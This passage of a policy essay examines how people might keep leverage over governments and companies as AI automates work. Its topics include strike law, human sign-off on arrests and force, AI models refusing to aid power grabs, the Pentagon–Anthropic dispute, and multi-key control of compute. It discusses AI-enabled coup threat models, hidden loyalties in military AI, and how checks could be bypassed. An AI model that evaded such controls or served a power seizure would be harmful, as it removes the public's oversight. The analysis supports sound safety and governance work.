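| Elections | Officials, soldiers, foreign states or law-abiding machines | Yes today; less so if machines or rival institutions enforce the result |
| Constitutional courts | Another part of the state that has force | Partly; courts can use institutions' leverage instead |
| Owning capital | Courts and police | Yes, indirectly, through whatever keeps the courts and police honest |
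| Consumer spending | Whoever guarantees people's income | Yes, unless goodwill provides the income |
| Rulers' goodwill | Nobody, while it lasts | No |
| AI systems' goodwill | Nobody, if developers get it right | No |

The goodwill of those in power is the only protection that doesn't depend at all on people's ability to disrupt, but it is also the hardest for people to restore once lost. Elections, courts and property rights could survive the loss of the public's leverage if control of force stayed divided, or if the machines that controlled it would refuse unlawful orders. Neither condition will arise automatically, and people can best insist on both while governments and companies still need them.

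## Laws and technical designs that preserve human leverage

People could try to protect the leverage they have now, or build new forms of it into laws and machines. It helps to ask of any such measure whose leverage it protects, who could repeal or bypass it, what burden it places on everyone else, and whether it would still work once nobody needed people's labour. Labour law has the longest record of protecting leverage, but most of it helps people only while employers need them. Rules about who controls machines might still work after full automation, but few exist yet.

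### The right to strike and its limits

A right to strike gives workers little leverage if their employer can easily replace them. Since the Mackay Radio case, American employers have been free to replace most strikers permanently. Canada, by contrast, has since June 2025 barred airlines and other federally regulated employers from using new hires or contractors to do strikers' work, except to prevent serious dangers such as a threat to life. South Korea also restricts outside replacements.

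These laws limit which people an employer may use, and it is unclear whether they cover software. Legislators could forbid employers to start using AI for strikers' work during a dispute, but a company that expected a strike would install the AI beforehand.

Many countries also make strikers keep some work going, because a sudden stoppage could endanger people or destroy property. A 2026 dispute at Samsung Biologics, a South Korean sister company of Samsung Electronics, showed how broadly such a *minimum-service rule* can apply. The company makes drugs from living cells for other companies. Workers thaw frozen cells, grow them in flasks and then in large tanks, and harvest, purify and bottle what the cells produce. If they stop partway, the batch can spoil.

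South Korean law requires work that prevents materials or products from spoiling to continue as usual during a labor dispute. In April the Incheon District Court refused to ban a strike planned for May at Samsung Biologics but restricted strike action in the final stages of production, according to The Korea Times' *Court ruling undermines Samsung Biologics labor union's strike plans* (2026). The court reasoned that ruined batches could disrupt patients' treatment as well as the company's business, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Restricts 'Samsung Biologics Union Strike'*.

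About 2,800 workers then went on strike for five days. One brokerage estimated that this cost the company roughly 150 billion won in sales. The union reportedly told staff in the restricted processes to join (Kang, 2026). The company had asked for a penalty of 100 million won per violation (Financial News, 2026), but the court set it at 20 million, about $15,000.

In October an appeal court extended the restriction from three processes to all nine that the company had listed (Kim, 2026, *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes*). The union must not interfere with normal staffing, hours or output in any of them (전, 2026, *법원, 삼성바이오 노조 2차 총파업 제동⋯쟁의 제한 공정 9개로 확대*). The union gave up its plan for a second full strike. Instead, about 400 of its 4,000 members, many of them in quality control and logistics, began a three-week partial strike on 6 November.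 Nam judged the risk of major disruption relatively low (2026, *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike*).

According to the South Korean news site News Tomato, the lower court protected only finishing work on nearly complete products, while the appeal court protected any work whose interruption might cause spoilage. The union objects that the appeal court's standard covers every continuous process in which a stoppage causes a loss. The objection is strong, because a strike works by causing a loss. The law protects perishable products whether or not anyone's health depends on them, although patients do need these drugs. The International Labour Organization's experts accept strike bans mainly where a stoppage would endanger life, safety or health, and they expect workers who lose the right to strike to get impartial arbitration in return.

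The appeal court's order makes one exception, for cells that workers thaw during the strike. Cells already in use can last for several months or longer (Kan, 2026, *Samsung Biologics union to launch second strike despite court injunction*), so the exception would help strikers only in a very long dispute. The union's lawyer also doubted that workers could separate work on new cells from work on existing ones in practice. But the idea is sensible, because strikers who finish the batches already in the tanks but start no new ones avoid waste and can still stop production.

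Minimum-service rules will matter more as factories automate, because many of the remaining workers will be there to prevent damage. An order that kept all of them at work would remove the extra leverage that partial automation can give a small group of workers. Three days before its chip workers' planned strike in May, Samsung Electronics won a narrower order that required usual staffing for key safety and facility-protection work, according to ANI's *Korean district court restricts Samsung union strike scope ahead of planned walkout* (2026).

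### Bargaining over automation

Unions can also strike to win rules on how employers use AI. American film and television actors stopped work for 118 days in 2023. Their union says it won more than $1 billion in gains and its first protections on AI, according to Rutgers University's summary of a study by Emma May and Britt Paris. Under the contract, studios need an actor's consent to make a digital copy of them and have to pay for using it. A studio that wants to replace a human performer with a wholly artificial one has to notify the union and bargain, but it can still go ahead.

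The contract therefore protects actors best when a studio wants a particular person's face or voice, and much less against an artificial performer that resembles nobody real. It was due to expire in June 2026, so the actors needed enough leverage to win its protections again.

May and Paris found that AI's unclear status in American labour law holds unions back. Employers must bargain over *mandatory* subjects such as pay, and workers can strike over them, but employers can refuse to discuss *permissive* subjects. May and Paris want AI to count more broadly as a permissive subject, which would still let employers refuse to discuss it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes further and proposes making AI and other new technology a mandatory subject for state and local government workers.

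The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) supports the PRO Act, a bill that would ban the permanent replacement of strikers. The House passed versions of it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not. An earlier joint agenda, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, also asks Congress to clarify workers' right to bargain about AI and to ban employers from using AI to fire people without human involvement. Its proposed ban on monitoring workers' union activity may matter more for leverage, since an employer that can identify organisers early may never face a strike.

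Several groups also favour *sectoral bargaining*, in which one agreement covers a whole industry. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership alone is sometimes not enough, and the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* also proposes boards to set standards for each industry. A sectoral agreement would stop rivals in the industry from undercutting employers who kept to its terms, as rivals had undercut the hosiers of 1811. It would not stop foreign competitors or new companies in another industry from automating.

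These measures have drawbacks. A union with a veto over new machines could use it to preserve wasteful work at customers' expense. The measures also mainly protect people who have jobs. A legal duty to bargain requires an employer to negotiate but not to agree to anything, and a union would have little to offer if AI could do its members' work.

### People who have to say yes

A law can make a government need people even when machines could do the work, by requiring a person's approval before a machine uses force or the police make an arrest. The criminal jury already works this way. In 1670 an English jury refused to convict two Quaker preachers, William Penn and William Mead. The court locked up the jurors without food and fined them. One of them, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment, and a higher court decided that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict.

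A state that obeys this rule needs the agreement of ordinary citizens to convict anyone who insists on a jury trial, however many robots it owns. Courts choose jurors largely by lot, so the power does not belong to a few well-placed workers. But jurors can abuse it. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black teenager, and within months they admitted in a magazine that they had killed him.

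Governments can also bypass a required human role without removing it from the law. Juries in the United States keep their formal power but seldom get to use it in federal cases, because more than nine in ten federal convictions now come from guilty pleas. Defendants plead guilty partly because prosecutors offer them shorter sentences for giving up their right to a trial.

AI is most likely to turn human approval into a formality by producing more decisions than people can examine. If a system recommends 600 arrests a day, one officer reviewing them all in a ten-hour shift has a minute for each. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers who approved bombing targets picked by a system called Lavender had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly checking that the target was male. Israel's army disputed the report and said its analysts examined targets independently.

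More time would not be enough if the officer saw only the information the system selected. The officer would also have little reason to disagree. If the system is right 95% of the time, an officer who approves everything will be wrong in one case out of 20 and can blame the machine, while an officer who refuses has to explain why and will be blamed if the suspect later commits a crime. After a few years of routine approval, officers may no longer know how to judge a case themselves, and their managers will ask whether they are still needed.

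An approval means more if the reviewers can investigate for themselves, have secure jobs, and do not have to explain a refusal. The machine should also stop if nobody answers. These conditions slow decisions, which would be intolerable in missile defense. They are more practical for mass arrests, postponing an election or using troops against civilians, since a government can rarely justify doing these things in seconds.

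It also matters who holds the role. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States the president alone can give that order, so the agreement preserves human control without giving the public any leverage.

A human role of this kind could still give people leverage after they had lost their economic importance, because the law would require their involvement. But whoever controls the machines might remove the step at which the machines wait for a human's answer, and then only the machines could refuse an order.

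### AI systems that refuse

Some developers already try to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally required, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

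Claude's constitution absolutely forbids it to help with the most severe and flagrant attempts to seize power. In less obvious cases, Claude is supposed to ask whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article, describes this as active encouragement of conscientious objection. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is less specific about coups, but it includes a promise not to let OpenAI's models be used to erode participation in civic processes.

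Soldiers decide separately whether to refuse an order, while copies of one AI model will usually all make the same decision. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent 10% chance of refusing an order to fire. About 100 will refuse, and others may follow. If there is instead a 10% chance that a model's training led it to refuse that order, probably either all 1,000 copies will refuse or none will. Nine times out of ten, the ruler meets no resistance. In the tenth case the ruler has no force left, whereas most mutinies leave the ruler with some.

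Soldiers can also see the crowd in front of them, while an AI system may handle one small part of a plan, such as matching names to addresses, without learning its purpose. Anthropic accepts that Claude could unknowingly contribute to an outcome the constitution is meant to prevent.

The constitution's absolute rules restrict what Claude does but don't require it to stop anyone else, so it can always comply by refusing. Defecting soldiers may go further and protect protesters, as some did in the Philippines in 1986. But few people would want an armed AI system to change sides, because it might be wrong about which side was legitimate.

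The most important difference between a soldier and a model is that a developer can retrain the model. A government has to persuade, pay or frighten each soldier whose mind it wants to change, whereas a company could remove a model's objections once and copy the result everywhere. Anthropic's constitution covers its main Claude models but not necessarily those it builds for specialised uses, which could well include military systems.

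Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change and Anthropic will need to correct its mistakes. That is reasonable, but it means the document cannot yet bind Anthropic as a national constitution binds a government. An article in Lawfare makes the related point that a political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do.

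AI refusal could work in a world that no longer needed human labour, and it would do little harm except when a model wrongly refused a lawful request. But it would protect the public only if the training worked and nobody could secretly undo it. If a developer could change the refusal rules without anyone else's approval, the developer would hold the leverage.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

One developer, Anthropic, tried to use that leverage in a dispute with the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work. Within hours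 of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

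The government had a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army cannot safely depend on a supplier that might change its weapons' behaviour during a war. A foreign government or a criminal could also try to take over whatever channel the supplier used to make such changes.

But a supplier needs some influence over its models to stop them from being used illegally. If courts treat that influence as a danger, a company that wants military customers has a reason to give it up. The California ruling protected what Anthropic said, which is narrower than a right to decide how the military uses AI.

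The dispute also showed that one supplier has little leverage when others are available. Anthropic could withhold its product but not deprive the Pentagon of advanced AI, much as a single general could not keep the Chinese army out of Beijing. All large suppliers acting together would have far more leverage, but the public would have good reason to worry about a group of companies that could disarm its government.

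### Dividing control

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Buying from several providers is a good defence against hidden loyalties, because a single provider is less likely to have compromised every system. It could also make refusal more effective, depending on how the government uses the providers.

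A government that can switch between AI suppliers is better protected against their mistakes and blackmail, but it can also get around their objections more easily. Suppose three suppliers' AIs each have an independent 50% chance of refusing an illegal order. If any one of them can carry out the order alone, it is blocked only if all three refuse, which has a 12.5% chance. If the order needs all three to cooperate, one refusal is enough, and the chance of blocking it rises to 87.5%.

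Authority over computing power and shutdown could work on the same principle. A large data centre could require approval for certain uses from several people in different institutions, each holding a separate digital key. It is hard to decide how many of them must agree. In the invented example below, each of seven keyholders has an independent 20% chance of approving an abuse and a 20% chance of blocking something useful for selfish or mistaken reasons.

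| Approvals needed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that something useful is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 79% | 0.001% |
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.001% | 79% |

Poland's old parliament was close to the bottom row of the table. From 1652 a single member could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign powers bribed members to do so. The country struggled to reform its government or pay for an adequate army, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided it among themselves. The unanimity requirement protected every member's leverage but weakened the state that could have protected them all.

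Setting different thresholds for different acts makes sense. Most people would want many keys to release a weapon and fewer to stop one. Shutting down a system that runs hospitals is harder to classify, because that could kill people too. The figures also hold only if the keyholders decide independently, and a president who can dismiss all seven may in effect control every key.

Laws could also make a ruler's powers expire unless others agree to renew them. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 banned a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament then passed the laws on military discipline for about a year at a time. A king who ruled without Parliament would soon have had no legal way to make his soldiers obey. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless somebody renews their licence, which could apply the same rule to AI. A ruler who relied on these chips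 would have to win approval repeatedly, and opponents would not have to organise a shutdown. However, the owner might disable the lock, or an enemy might trigger it.

These measures protect institutions first. Ordinary people would benefit if they elected some of the keyholders, or if some were chosen by lottery, as jurors are. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards while seizing power. It expects some to be harder to remove, such as limits that a supplier enforces technically, but the Pentagon's response to Anthropic suggests that governments will resist those.

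Wide ownership of AI companies might also divide control, but only if the shares carry votes that their owners use. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta with a much smaller fraction of its shares. Most small investors hold shares through funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf. Under either arrangement, many people would share the profits but have almost no say over the AI systems.

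### Taxing AI use

A tax can give people a share of AI's income without requiring them to invest. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Under a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the tax, so countries without large AI companies would also receive revenue.

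An AI company could evade a token tax by misreporting how many tokens it had sold. Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud companies that run the models act as auditors. A cloud company would first estimate the count from outside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard charge based on average use, and if necessary it would inspect the model's inner workings. Auditing is harder when a business runs a model on its own computers, which they list as an unsolved problem. They also take seriously the objections that a token tax could discourage innovation, that countries with the biggest AI companies could veto it, and that a tax on computation would be better.

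The tax is also a weak replacement for leverage because it would apply only to AI services that consumers buy. Sales between businesses would be exempt to avoid discouraging investment, so a company that replaced its accounts department with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it used. If Binder is right that businesses in an automated economy could trade mostly with one another, the tax would raise the least revenue at the time people most needed it. Irwin and colleagues design the tax for a period in which people are still the main consumers, and set aside the more extreme case in which they no longer are.

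During that period, though, the money could also strengthen people's leverage. A household with a regular payment that did not depend on an employer could hold out longer in a strike, just as it can with strike pay. This would help only if the payment continued during the strike, and a government facing a general strike would be tempted to stop it.

### Using leverage before it disappears

The commitment problem gives people who expect to lose their leverage a strong reason to exchange it for something lasting. West German steelworkers and miners managed this. In the winter of 1950–51, they voted overwhelmingly to strike unless they got equal representation on their companies' supervisory boards, which appoint the managers. Parliament granted it by law. The law is still in force, although the strike threat that won it is long gone and Germany closed its last hard-coal mine in 2018.

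A later law gave weaker representation to workers in other companies with more than 2,000 employees. Both laws apply based on the number of employees, so full automation would in practice make them ineffective. A company that replaced most of its staff with machines could fall below the threshold and lose the worker members of its board, even with the law still in force. To last, a similar institution would have to give seats to citizens or customers instead.

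Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, propose using labour unrest to win an enforceable international ban on research into the most advanced AI, mainly to prevent AI from destroying humanity. They are responding to three other philosophers, who suggested that campaigners allow AI accidents to happen and use them to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred think accidents are too unpredictable, and that a company could dismiss a small one as a fault it had fixed. They think mass unemployment would be harder to explain away and would bring in unions and small businesses that take little interest in AI safety.

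They think the shock would have to be sudden, because if jobs disappeared slowly, governments could quiet people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for not learning new skills. They therefore conclude that campaigners might have to oppose job protections, taxes on AI and basic incomes in the short run, because these would reduce the anger the plan depends on.

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious but argue that it is better than allowing accidents, because people generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines. But a firm that automates does not usually want its former employees to suffer, whereas this plan depends on their suffering. The plan would also be hard to keep secret. A movement that had encouraged the layoffs could not easily lead the people who had lost their jobs, and Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether the two roles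 could be kept separate.

Unrest might also produce something other than a ban. They warn that it could bring an authoritarian government to power, raise the risk of war and give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. An authoritarian government would be more likely to buy surveillance systems than to give them up. The plan also assumes that workers in many countries would act together, but Samsung's chip workers could not stay united with colleagues in the same company, and American construction unions are lobbying for data centres.

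Another objection is that AI may become dangerous before it puts many people out of work, since a powerful model takes less time to develop than to spread through the economy. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will not keep funding research unless companies sell products along the way, so automation should come before dangerous AI. This is plausible for AI in general, but a company with patient investors could keep its most dangerous system to itself for a while.

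Even a successful movement could lose what it had won once its supporters went home, as the English peasants did in 1381. Public anger might be enough to pass a ban, but governments would have to enforce it for decades while companies and armies had a growing incentive to cheat.

A ban that worked would be harder to repeal than a promise of money, because employers and governments would still need people, who could strike or rebel to defend it. People would receive a basic income paid from the profits of full automation only after giving up that leverage, so they could not protect it in the same way. The ban would lose this advantage if some country secretly broke it, and the people relying on it might not find out until their work was no longer needed.
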